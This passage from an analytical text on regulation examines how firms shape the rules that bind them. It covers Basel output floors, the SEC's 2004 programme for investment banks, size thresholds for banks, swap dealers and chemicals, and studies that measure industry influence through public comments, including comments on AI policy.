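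The European Union has applied the floor since January 2025. It started at 50 percent, rose to 55 percent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. Some mortgages and company loans fall under more lenient rules until the end of 2032. The British regulator has postponed its version to January 2027, with the full 72.5 percent due in 2030.

The United States already had a different, stricter floor. The Collins Amendment to the *Dodd-Frank Act* (2010) requires the largest banks to also meet the minimum ratios using American standard weights, so their own models can't lower their required capital below that level. In July 2023 regulators proposed to end the use of banks' own models for loans but allow them for trading, subject to a 72.5 percent floor. Banks campaigned hard against the higher capital the proposal would require. The Federal Reserve outlined a milder version in September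 2024, but regulators had finalized neither version by the end of 2025.

### The SEC's programme for investment banks

In April 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, created a programme that combined both forms of self-determination. Large investment banks could choose whether to join, and the brokerage arm of a bank that joined could use its own models to calculate how much capital to set aside against falls in the value of its holdings. The SEC would supervise the parent company. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

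The firms and the SEC each got something they wanted. European law required foreign financial groups to have a supervisor for the whole group, and without one the American firms faced extra regulation in Europe. The SEC also estimated that the new method would reduce brokers' deductions from capital by about 40 percent on average. In return, the SEC could supervise the parent companies, which it had no power to do unless they agreed.

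By late September 2008, none of the five remained an independent investment bank under the programme. JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme on 26 September, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". The agency's inspector general had just reported that Bear Stearns met the programme's capital requirements until it collapsed.

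Many writers have since blamed the programme for letting the firms borrow far more, often mistakenly saying that the SEC abolished a rule limiting debt to 12 times capital. In their account, leverage then rose above 30 to 1. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division responsible, replied in 2009 that the agency had removed no such limit. Large brokers had for decades used a different test, based on what customers owed them, and neither test applied to the parent companies, whose leverage these writers were quoting. *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (2012), by the economist Andrew Lo, traces how the mistake spread and cites GAO figures showing that some of the firms were more leveraged in 1998 than in 2006.

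Sirri and Lo are right about the 12-to-1 limit. Leverage rose at the five firms between 2004 and 2007, and lower deductions may have made that easier, but nobody has shown how much of the rise the programme caused. Supervision was the clearer failure. The SEC gained access to firms it could not previously examine, then relied on risk measures under which Bear Stearns passed until the week it failed.

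### When the firm's own judgment is good enough

Firms usually know more than their regulators. A bank has years of records on its borrowers, and a food company knows how it makes an ingredient and how much of it goes into each product. Self-assessment is also quicker. *Generally recognized as safe (GRAS)* (2004) argues that expert reviews arranged by companies are no better or worse than FDA's own but are often faster. Food companies still say their reviews are just as rigorous as FDA's. For an ingredient that is very likely harmless, Kaplow's comparison of harm and cost would favour letting the maker decide.

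But this argument supports requiring firms to supply what they know. Whether they should also make the final decision depends on how soon a wrong answer would become visible and whether anyone independent is checking.

Trading models come closest to meeting these conditions. Under the 1996 rules, a bank's model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 percent of days, and the bank compares this estimate with its actual results over 250 trading days. If the model is sound, losses should exceed the estimate on two or three of those days. If they exceed it on five or more, the bank's required capital can rise, and at ten, regulators presume that the model is wrong. Even so, a poor model can look good when markets are calm for a year, and in 2007 and 2008 many banks lost far more than their models had estimated.

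Loan models are harder to check because defaults are rare. Suppose a bank reports an annual default probability of 0.17 percent for each of 1,000 borrowers when the true figure is twice as high. It has forecast 1.7 defaults a year and should expect 3.4. If defaults are independent, the bank still has about a one in three chance of seeing two or fewer in a given year, which would seem to confirm its forecast. To detect the error, a supervisor would need many years of results or would have to compare several banks' estimates for the same borrower, as Plosser and Santos did.

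Their finding about weak banks also means that self-assessment is least reliable when it matters most. A bank close to its minimum capital has the strongest reason to understate its risk and the least capital to absorb the losses if its estimates are wrong. Estimates from banks with plenty of capital deserve more trust, because those banks gain little from understating risk.

Food ingredients are the hardest of these cases to check. An ingredient that makes people ill within hours may be traced, as tara flour was, but if one slightly raises the risk of a disease over twenty years, nobody can count the cases it caused and compare them with a forecast. When a company has kept its determination to itself, FDA doesn't know which ingredient to study. A compulsory notice would identify the ingredient, and if it included the company's evidence, outside scientists could check the reasoning without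 waiting for people to fall ill.

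## Size thresholds: banks, swap dealers and low-volume chemicals

A size threshold leaves less to a firm's judgment than a test such as "generally recognized as safe". Anyone with a bank's balance sheet can check whether it has 100 billion dollars in assets. But someone has to choose the threshold, and firms have considerable control over their own size. American regulators of banks, derivatives and chemicals all use size thresholds to set the scope of their rules, and all the main thresholds are now at least twice as high as what officials or legislators first put forward.

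### How a number becomes a boundary

Writing a threshold takes four decisions: what to count, whose amounts to add together, over what period, and how much triggers the rule. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, counts the total assets of a whole banking group, averaged over four quarters. The European Union counts tonnes of a chemical per year, separately for each company that makes or imports it. Most of the argument is about the last decision, but the other three can matter as much. If ten importers each bring 900 kilograms of a substance into the EU in a year, the total is nine tonnes, but none of them reaches the one-tonne threshold for registering it.

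Compliance costs also jump at a threshold. Banks say that passing 100 billion dollars in assets can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year in compliance staff, risk systems and reporting, according to a Reuters report relayed in 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026). Suppose a bank earns 1 percent on its assets and passing the threshold adds 30 million dollars a year in costs. At 99 billion in assets, the bank earns 990 million. It would need 102 billion to earn as much after paying the added costs, so growing to 101 billion would leave it worse off.

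A firm near a size threshold can lobby to have it raised, keep its size just below it, or reorganise so that the regulator has less to count. In 2018 the strict rules applied to bank holding companies, so Zions, a Utah bank with about 66 billion dollars in assets, merged its holding company into the bank. With regulators' consent, it left the scope of those rules without shrinking.

### The 50 billion dollar line

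After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted closer supervision of large banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required "enhanced prudential standards" for every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. These included stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession, and rules on liquidity, meaning the cash and easily sold assets a bank keeps to meet withdrawals.

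The $50 billion threshold had little evidence behind it. At a March 2015 hearing, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks* (2016), the chairman, Richard Shelby, complained that in five years nobody had properly explained where it came from. Oliver Ireland, a former Fed lawyer, cited a government study in which the systemic risk of banks above the threshold varied by a factor of more than 100. Kini (2015) told a House committee that there was no evidence that a bank with $49 billion in assets becomes systemically important at $51 billion, and that the threshold did not rise as the economy grew.

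Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that Congress had never aimed the rules only at banks whose collapse would threaten the whole system. He said National City, a Cleveland bank that did not survive 2008, had done great damage to its own community. He also said regulators could ease some of the burden without a new law, because Congress had already told them not to treat a $50 billion bank like a $2 trillion one.

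Some regulators wanted a change too. In 2014, Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor who led its work on bank regulation, had suggested a threshold of about $100 billion. Janet Yellen, the Fed chair, testified in July 2015 that she would support some flexibility over which banks the standards covered, as Shelby recalled at a later hearing of the Senate Banking Committee (2016).

Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), proposed a much higher threshold of 250 billion dollars. His bank served technology companies and their investors. It had about 40 billion dollars in assets, and Becker expected it to reach 50 billion soon. In his written statement for the March hearing, quoted by the investigative news site The Lever, he said that without a higher threshold SVB would have to divert resources from lending to compliance. He wrote that this would not meaningfully reduce risk,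 given the "low risk profile of our activities and business model".

The bank had been trying to influence the boundary for years. Its parent company, SVB Financial Group (2012), warned in a comment letter on the Fed's draft standards that requirements for large banks could trickle down to smaller ones. In May 2015 dozens of its peers backed Shelby's bill to change the threshold, according to SVB's *Sixty-Two Mid-Size and Regional Banks Write in Support of Shelby Systemic Risk* (2015). SVB spent more than half a million dollars on federal lobbying over the next three years, and Vallardes (2023) told senators that almost 400 financial institutions lobbied for the law that Congress passed.

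Fifty Republican and 17 Democratic senators voted for that law, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018. It raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply the standards to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed wrote lighter rules for banks between the two figures.

The banks' intent and efforts are documented, whereas Carpenter and Moss could not find as much evidence for the airlines. It is less clear whether the banks caused the change. Two senior Fed officials had conceded that the old threshold was too low or too rigid, and Congress might have raised it to $100 billion without a campaign. The further increase to $250 billion is harder to explain without the banks. Even so, Congress left the Fed free to reverse most of that increase, and the Fed chose to reverse only part of it.

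### Whether the old rules would have saved Silicon Valley Bank

SVB's parent tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as start-ups deposited the money they had raised from investors. It put much of the money into long-term bonds. Interest rates rose in 2022, which lowered the value of existing bonds. A ten-year bond paying 1.5 percent loses about a fifth of its price if new ones pay 4 percent.

On 8 March 2023 the company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of 1.8 billion dollars and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than 40 billion dollars the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than 100 billion the day after, together about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. California closed the bank on 10 March. The bank had held about 209 billion dollars in assets at the end of 2022, so it was still below Becker's proposed threshold when it failed.

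The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also blamed supervisors, who underestimated the bank's weaknesses and then failed to make it fix the ones they had found. The fourth cause it listed was the loosening of rules in 2018 and 2019, together with a policy change that made supervisors less assertive.

The review applied the older rules to SVB's accounts to judge the effect of the looser ones. SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17 percent short in February 2023. It would also have had to count the fall in value of its available-for-sale bonds, which would have cut its reported capital by $1.9 billion. Under the newer rules, it had a long transition period, and its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024.

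According to the review, the higher requirements under the older rules would probably have made the bank more resilient but "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

Several facts support that caution. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) notes that the Fed's severe stress scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates. Falling rates raise bond prices, so a test on that scenario would have shown SVB's main weakness as a strength. However, the Fed had used more scenarios before the 2018 law, and one of those might have included rising rates. Liquidity rules also treated government bonds as safe however far their prices had fallen. The capital rule in the Fed's estimate covered only bonds available for sale, but SVB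 had classed most of its bonds as held to maturity. Its annual accounts put the unrecorded loss on those at about $15 billion.

Before 2019, the liquidity and capital rules in the Fed's estimate applied to groups with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, so they did not depend on the $50 billion threshold. SVB's parent, with $212 billion in assets, could have met only the foreign exposure test. The review acknowledges in a footnote that the company might have managed its size and foreign business to avoid meeting either test.

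The best evidence that raising a size threshold did harm comes from bank supervision. In July 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for supervision by its large-bank team from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed closer scrutiny of SVB by at least three years. During that time, a team of about eight people who were used to supervising smaller banks rated SVB's management satisfactory. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. The large-bank team that later took over had 20 people, but it inherited the good ratings and found it awkward to lower them quickly.

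The Fed's inspector general reached a similar conclusion on this point but disagreed on others. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general did not blame the lighter rules for weak supervision, except for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

The failure also weakened an argument for the 2018 law, that banks with less than 250 billion dollars in assets posed little systemic risk. Signature Bank failed two days after SVB. It had no holding company, so most of the enhanced standards would not have applied to it whatever its size. Regulators feared a general run and guaranteed even the uninsured deposits at both banks, under an exception the law reserves for systemic risk.

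### Where the bank lines stand in late 2026

The lines have not moved since 2019. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* sets out the Fed's four categories, which also use measures such as foreign business and short-term funding:

| Category | Main size test |
|---|---|
| I | The eight American banks that regulators class as globally systemic |
| II | 700 billion dollars or more |
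| III | 250 to 700 billion |
| IV | 100 to 250 billion |

The bank thresholds may soon rise. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the Fed was considering raising the threshold for some requirements from $100 billion to about $150 billion, and for those that start at $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion. U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist would have more room to grow before the strictest rules applied. Pinnacle and one or two other banks could escape some rules that now apply to them. The Fed can't make all these changes alone, because Congress requires stress tests in the $100 billion tier and enhanced standards above $250 billion.

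Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in October that the Fed would consider new thresholds later in the year (Berry 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). On 1 December she testified that the Fed was still developing the proposal, which would update the thresholds every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

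As Bowman argues, a fixed dollar threshold gets stricter as the economy grows, even if a bank's relative size stays the same. But the adjusted threshold depends heavily on the starting year. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* estimates that adjusting the 2019 thresholds for growth in nominal GDP would raise them by 41.8 percent, taking the lowest to about $142 billion. Nominal GDP has roughly doubled since 2010, so adjusting the original $50 billion threshold in the same way gives about $100 billion, which is where the lowest threshold already is.

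In March 2026 regulators proposed a rule to address the problem that brought SVB down. Banks with 100 to 700 billion dollars in assets would have to count most unrealised gains and losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital, phased in over five years, as the law firm Orrick (2026) explains. The proposal would tighten this duty while the Fed considers raising the size threshold for some others.

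### Swap dealers: from 100 million to 8 billion

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or the price of oil. Dealers sell swaps to customers who want to pass on a risk. The insurer AIG nearly collapsed in 2008 after selling swaps it couldn't pay on, and the Dodd-Frank Act required dealers to register, hold capital and follow rules on treating customers fairly. The Act also required regulators to exempt firms that do only a minimal amount of dealing, but it didn't specify the amount.

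In December 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, and the SEC proposed to exempt dealers with up to 100 million dollars of new swaps in twelve months. The limit applied to notional value, the sum used to calculate the parties' payments, which is usually far more than either stands to lose. An exempt dealer could also have no more than 15 customers and 20 swaps. One interest-rate swap with a large company can exceed 100 million dollars, so the proposal would have exempted very few active dealers.

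Energy companies, commodity traders and smaller banks objected, and several asked for a limit in the billions. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that includes consumer groups and unions, wanted to keep the exemption narrow. In April 2012 the agencies chose 3 billion dollars, or about 0.001 percent of an American market they estimated at 300 trillion. But they let dealers use a limit of 8 billion, 80 times the original proposal, for the first few years while the CFTC collected data.

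The threshold was due to fall to 3 billion at the end of 2017 without a further vote, so the industry needed the CFTC to act to prevent it. Verizon, by contrast, had won its exemption because the FCC did nothing. The CFTC postponed the fall by a year in 2016 and by another year in 2017, then cancelled it in November 2018. Banks and trade groups, including the swaps association that had earlier argued for letting banks use their own credit models, supported keeping the threshold at 8 billion. Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial rules, opposed it.

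The CFTC defended its decision with figures on coverage. For swaps on interest rates, credit, currencies and shares, registered dealers were on at least one side of about 98 percent of trades in 2017, and more than 99 percent by notional value. Lowering the limit to $3 billion would have added a tiny fraction of a percent by value. For swaps on commodities such as oil, the share of trades was only about 86 percent, and the CFTC had no reliable figure for their value.

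These numbers are fair evidence that small dealers don't threaten the financial system. They are less useful for judging whether small dealers' customers need protection, because the CFTC counted a swap as covered if either party was a registered dealer. Suppose the biggest banks are party to 980 of every 1,000 swaps. Coverage would then be at least 98 percent however generous the exemption is for everyone else, even if all the customers in the other 20 swaps were badly treated.

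The industry got the threshold it wanted, but there is little evidence that it captured the CFTC. The first proposal predated any comprehensive data on swaps, so an honest regulator could well have concluded that $100 million was too low. Registration is also expensive, and the CFTC argued that a lower limit would push small dealers out and leave customers with less choice. Under Kaplow's comparison of harm and cost, that could justify some exemption, but it doesn't establish that $8 billion was a better threshold than $3 billion.

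The largest banks could never stay below either threshold, but they could change which trades counted. Under guidance the CFTC issued in 2013, many American rules applied to swaps by an American bank's foreign affiliate if the parent guaranteed them, even when the customer was foreign. Without a guarantee, most of those rules did not apply, and the affiliate's trades with foreign customers did not count toward the dealer threshold.

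Banks therefore removed the guarantees. In *U.S. banks moved billions of dollars in trades beyond Washington's reach* (2015), the Reuters reporter Charles Levinson found that by December 2014 some American swaps markets had lost 95 percent of their trading volume in less than two years. Often the same bank was still trading with the same customer, but through an affiliate in London.

When a guarantee is removed, the customer loses its legal claim on the American parent, though British and European regulators supervise the affiliate. But a parent may rescue an affiliate even when it has no duty to. Citigroup did this in December 2007, when it took $49 billion of assets from investment funds it had sponsored onto its own balance sheet. If a parent would do the same for its swaps affiliate, the risk stays in the United States even after the trades have left American regulation.

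### Chemicals made in small amounts

A company that plans to make only a small amount of a new chemical can get a shorter review under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Normally the company notifies EPA 90 days before production. Under the low-volume exemption, EPA has 30 days to decide whether the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk. An exempted chemical stays off the public inventory of substances in commerce. EPA set the limit at 1,000 kilograms a year in 1985 and raised it to 10,000 in 1995.

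Tonnage is a reasonable guide to exposure for a chemical that breaks down quickly and is only mildly toxic, but a poor one for PFAS, a large family of chemicals used in non-stick coatings, firefighting foam and electronics. People call them "forever chemicals" because many barely break down. If a company releases the full 10,000 kilograms of such a substance each year, 200,000 kilograms will have built up after twenty years without the company ever exceeding the annual limit.

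EPA nevertheless granted about 600 low-volume exemptions for PFAS. In April 2021 it announced that it would generally refuse new ones, and it later asked companies to give up the exemptions they had. A December 2024 rule made PFAS ineligible for new exemptions but let companies keep those EPA had already granted.

The agency looked at each of these chemicals, which FDA cannot do for a food ingredient that nobody reports. But 30 days left little time to obtain new test results, and few results already existed for many PFAS.

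The European Union used a volume threshold to bring old chemicals into regulation. Its earlier law had required notification of new substances from as little as 10 kilograms a year, but exempted about 100,000 substances that were on the market before September 1981. The REACH regulation replaced this double standard in 2007. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year, old or new, must now register it and supply safety data. Companies must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

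The one-tonne threshold was therefore a hundred times looser for new substances but much stricter for old ones. By the final deadline for registering old substances, in 2018, companies had registered about 21,500 substances, and the companies, not a regulator, had to produce the data.

Industry did win concessions. The European Commission's draft of May 2003 would have required a chemical safety report for every registered substance. Chemical companies campaigned against the cost, and in September the leaders of Britain, France and Germany wrote to the Commission to warn about competitiveness. The Commission's October proposal required the report only for substances registered at 10 tonnes a year or more, and reduced the data required below that amount. The timing fits the companies' claim that they influenced the change, but the Commission may also have had other reasons. It had received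 thousands of comments in a public consultation that summer, and testing a substance that sells only two tonnes a year can cost more than the substance earns.

### Firms that stop just short of the line

Normally there are slightly fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49, and slightly fewer again with 51. If firms stay small to avoid a rule that starts at 50, there should be unusually many firms just below that number and unusually few at or just above it. Researchers look for this pattern, which they call bunching.

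France is the best-known case. A firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used French tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found more than twice as many manufacturers with 49 employees as with 50.

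They then fitted a model of how large each firm would have grown without the rules. The bunching matched what they would expect if crossing the line acted like a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the cost to society at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely to absorb the burden. Most of the difference comes from unemployment, so the larger figure depends on an assumption about French wages as well as on the bunching. Small firms gained because they faced less competition from rivals that had stopped growing. Stigler would have predicted this effect for a rule that binds only bigger firms.

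Some of the firms may have been bigger than they reported. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier (2010), working at the French statistics office, compared the tax records with social security records, which list individual workers. The drop at 50 was much smaller in the social security data. A firm has some freedom in how it counts part-time and temporary staff on a tax form, so part of the bunching probably reflects favourable counting rather than lost jobs. The damage to the economy would then be smaller than the model implies, but some firms that ought to obey the rule would be escaping it.

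Banks are harder to study because there are far fewer of them, particularly near 50 billion dollars. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao examined the Dodd-Frank thresholds at 10 billion and 50 billion. Crossing the lower threshold brought supervision by the consumer finance regulator and a cap on debit card fees, among other things. They compared the actual spread of bank sizes with the spread their model predicted without a threshold. The more profit a bank gives up by not growing past a threshold, the more it must expect crossing to cost.

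The costs inferred from banks' decisions to stay small and avoid a rule were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. Those decisions are probably better evidence than the estimates, because a bank gives up profit by staying small but loses nothing by exaggerating in a letter to Congress. A regulator that relies on the banks' figures may therefore set a threshold too high.

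The small number of mergers is a rougher sign that banks avoid the thresholds. Over the past decade, banks with between 50 and 700 billion dollars in assets announced only 33 purchases of other banks, and people familiar with the Fed's plan expect more if the thresholds rise. An acquisition can take a bank past the unprofitable range just above a threshold in one step. But slow approvals, high prices and other factors also hold mergers back, and a count of deals with no comparison group can't separate their effects from the threshold's.

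## How much industry participation moves rules: the statistical evidence

Historians tend to study a firm's lobbying when the firm got its way and something then went wrong, as with Silicon Valley Bank. If firms asked for an exemption in 100 rules and got it in five, a book about those five would make regulators look helpless. To find out how often firms succeed, researchers need a sample of rules chosen without regard to the outcome.

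American rulemaking offers such samples. An agency publishes a proposed rule, usually gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment, and then issues the final rule. The final version consists of binding text and a preamble, in which the agency explains its choices and answers commenters. Most agencies post the comments online, so researchers can compare what firms asked for with what changed.

### Participation, influence and capture

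Counts of comments and meetings show who participated, but not whether a rule turned out differently because they did. To show that influence, a researcher needs the drafts from before and after participation, a record of what each participant wanted, and some reason to think the agency would not have made the change anyway. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires a shift away from the public interest.

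Statistics on comments can't show whether an agency narrowed a rule because industry gave it good information or because industry pressured it. Suppose an agency proposes to regulate 1,000 factories, and a trade association points out that 300 of them no longer use the chemical in question. The agency exempts those 300. The data would show an industry comment followed by a narrower rule that matches it. They would look the same if the association had pressured the agency into exempting 300 dangerous factories.

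### Who takes part

Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, collected all 264,709 comments on the rules that seven agencies wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act. They matched 5,869 of the commenting organisations to records of their wealth and compared them with similar organisations that had not commented.

About 12 percent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 3 percent of savings associations, 2 percent of credit unions and 0.2 percent of other nonprofits. The last figure is low partly because most nonprofits have nothing to do with finance. But the gap persisted among lenders of similar size. A commercial bank with about $1 billion in assets had an estimated 29 percent chance of commenting, compared with 12 percent for a savings association of that size. Within each group, wealthier organizations were also more likely to comment.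 The banks that commented had on average more than three times the assets of those that did not.

Industry also dominates meetings at the White House budget office, which reviews major rules before agencies issue them. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reported in *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* that 65 percent of the participants represented regulated industry and 12 percent represented public interest groups.

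Access can be just as unequal within an industry. Small banks were exempt from Dodd-Frank's cap on debit card fees, but they feared that the cap would become the market price for them too. Their association asked the Federal Reserve to make card networks keep a separate fee schedule for exempt banks. Fed officials met individually with JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and some regional banks, but with no small banks, and they did not grant the request. Carpenter and colleagues call the large banks' dominance only one possible explanation for that decision.

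### Whether comments change rules

Early research found little sign of a business advantage. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites two such studies, Golden (1998) and Nixon, Howard and DeWitt (2002).

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses supplied a larger share of the comments. The rules concerned transport and labour, so the result may not hold for agencies that regulate banks or drugs. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Susan Webb Yackee, 2006), a separate study of 40 rules, found that attention from Congress constrained the influence of interest groups, so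 an exemption should be easier to win when Congress pays it little attention.

Carpenter and colleagues tested whether wealth helps commenters change rules. They counted the words in phrases of at least ten words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. If a bank suggests a twelve-word definition and the agency adopts it verbatim, the bank's comment scores twelve. Comments from richer companies scored higher, while the pattern for nonprofits was less clear. Expertise seemed to explain much of the difference between companies. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more matching words, but campaign donations and total lobbying expenditure explained little. The law firm White & Case wrote the highest-scoring comment for the US Chamber of Commerce, Verizon and others. It included a marked-up draft of a whistleblower rule, and the SEC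 adopted several of the changes.

Some high scores came from critics of the industry. The advocacy group Occupy the SEC pointed out that a rule covered banks' investments but not those of their top employees, and the SEC widened the rule as the group suggested.

A serious weakness of this measure is that it counts matching words in the preamble as well as in the binding text, so an agency that quotes a bank's argument to reject it raises the bank's score. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, suggests that such cases are common. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they did this to build a record they could defend in court.

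His finding may also reconcile two studies of the SEC that Carpenter and colleagues describe. Ban and You found in 2019 that the SEC was more likely to name organisations in a preamble if they put more resources into lobbying. Rashin found in 2020 that an organisation's resources had no link to its success in changing a rule. The two studies can both be right if resources help an organisation get a response from the SEC more reliably than they help it change a rule.

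*When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies changed something on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. They acted on more than half of the requests for clearer wording, but on a significantly smaller share of the requests for a different policy. Objections to a rule's legal basis received the most detailed replies but rarely led to a change in policy. A request for an exemption is a request for a different policy, so its chance of success is probably lower than 42 percent.

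### Lobbying the White House review office

After considering the comments, an agency sends its draft of a major rule to the White House budget office for final review. Interest groups can ask for a meeting with the office too. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups had lobbied on only 126 of them. For these rules, Haeder and Yackee used software to compare the agency's draft with the published rule and found that a median of 11 percent of the text had changed.

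Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each meeting with only industry present was associated with 2.3 points more. The estimate for a meeting with only public interest groups was larger, at about 5 points, but it was not statistically significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 11.4 and contains the entire industry interval, about 0.6 to 4.0. Haeder and Yackee conclude that public interest groups do not appear to have the same influence as industry, but their figures don't establish this, because they are consistent with public interest groups having either no effect or a larger one than industry.

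The percentage also doesn't show whether a rule became weaker. In one case, drug companies lobbied on a rule to end the use of certain ozone-depleting inhalers, and one participant asked for more time for an asthma drug. The published rule gave the drug another year. No public interest group had lobbied on the rule. But in another case the lobbyist was a union of administrative law judges, and the published rule turned a mandatory scheduling programme that the union's members disliked into a three-year pilot.

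Haeder and Yackee present their results as an association that may or may not be causal. Groups might choose to lobby on rules that would have changed anyway, and a statistical correction can only partly account for that choice. But the study covers only the last stage of review, and any concession a group won earlier was already in the draft, so Haeder and Yackee call their estimate a floor.

### Nonprofits that echo their donors

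*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a regulator distrusts a company's figures and turns to a second source, such as a charity or a research group, the company may be funding that source. The study linked comments from 2003 to 2016 to the tax filings of corporate foundations, for 892 large firms and 11,002 nonprofits that had received grants from such foundations.

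A nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a firm if the firm's foundation had given it money in the preceding year. This compares different years for the same firm and nonprofit, so a shared interest in clean water, for example, can't explain the difference. The nonprofit's comment was also closer in wording to the firm's after a grant than at other times. When a recent grantee commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule more closely resembled the firm's comment. Given Love's finding, this last result is better evidence of the agency's attention than of a changed rule, and Bertrand and colleagues claim that it shows, at a minimum, attention.

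They give two explanations. Nonprofits may change their position for money. In an earlier case they cite, a dental association received $1 million from Coca-Cola's foundation and went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". Or a firm may pay nonprofits that already agree with it to speak up. The second explanation is more innocent, but it requires firms to spot a suitable ally just as a rule comes up, because the wording moves closer even within the same pair of firm and nonprofit. Either way, regulators who don't know about the grant can be misled into taking the nonprofit's comment as a sign of independent concern.

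On rules the government classed as significant, agencies received three comments from nonprofits with a financial tie to a commenting firm for every five comments from firms. About half of those ties involved a grant in the same year or the year before. The data on ties come from tax filings, which don't include gifts that companies or their executives made directly, so the true number of ties is probably higher.

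### Comments on AI policy

In a November 2026 paper, Tran and colleagues tested whether companies use public comments to dominate the evidence on AI. They gathered 40 dockets, the public files on proposed rules or requests for information, from ten federal agencies. They included only dockets that led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. Removing comments shorter than two pages, mass-campaign letters and supplementary attachments reduced 13,698 comments to 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand.

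Longer comments contain more citations, so the comparison holds length constant. The right-hand column applies the study's ratios to its estimate for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 8.6 |
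| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups cited them more than three times as often. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited no more research than their members did, but they cited more than three times as many legal sources, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to their associations.

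Tran and colleagues found that about half of the business comments cited the company's own material, but that other groups were just as likely to cite theirs. They had expected companies to do this more than others, because a study of the food industry had found that pattern. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all such citations. These 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities.

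These results weigh against the idea that AI companies capture agencies through comments alone. For that to work, the companies would have to supply most of the evidence in the file, with little from anyone else. In these dockets, universities and civil society groups submitted better-documented comments than the companies did. Some of those groups may take industry money, though, and the study did not check for the kind of tie that Bertrand and colleagues found.

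A count of citations is also an imperfect test of information capture. Wagner was concerned about the volume of information, which the comparison leaves out by holding length constant. The facts that give an AI company the most power over a regulator may also have no citation. A company describing what its unreleased model can do has no published source to cite, and the agency may have no one else to ask. Many of the dockets have not yet produced a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of the evidence affected the rules.

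The results also don't measure influence outside the docket. If a company hands a legislator a draft bill with a convenient threshold, or explains its wishes to an official in private, that influence doesn't appear in the comments. The company also has less need to submit a well-documented comment. Poorly documented business comments could therefore mean that companies have little influence or that they exert it elsewhere. Tran and colleagues note that the industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

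### What comparisons of drafts miss

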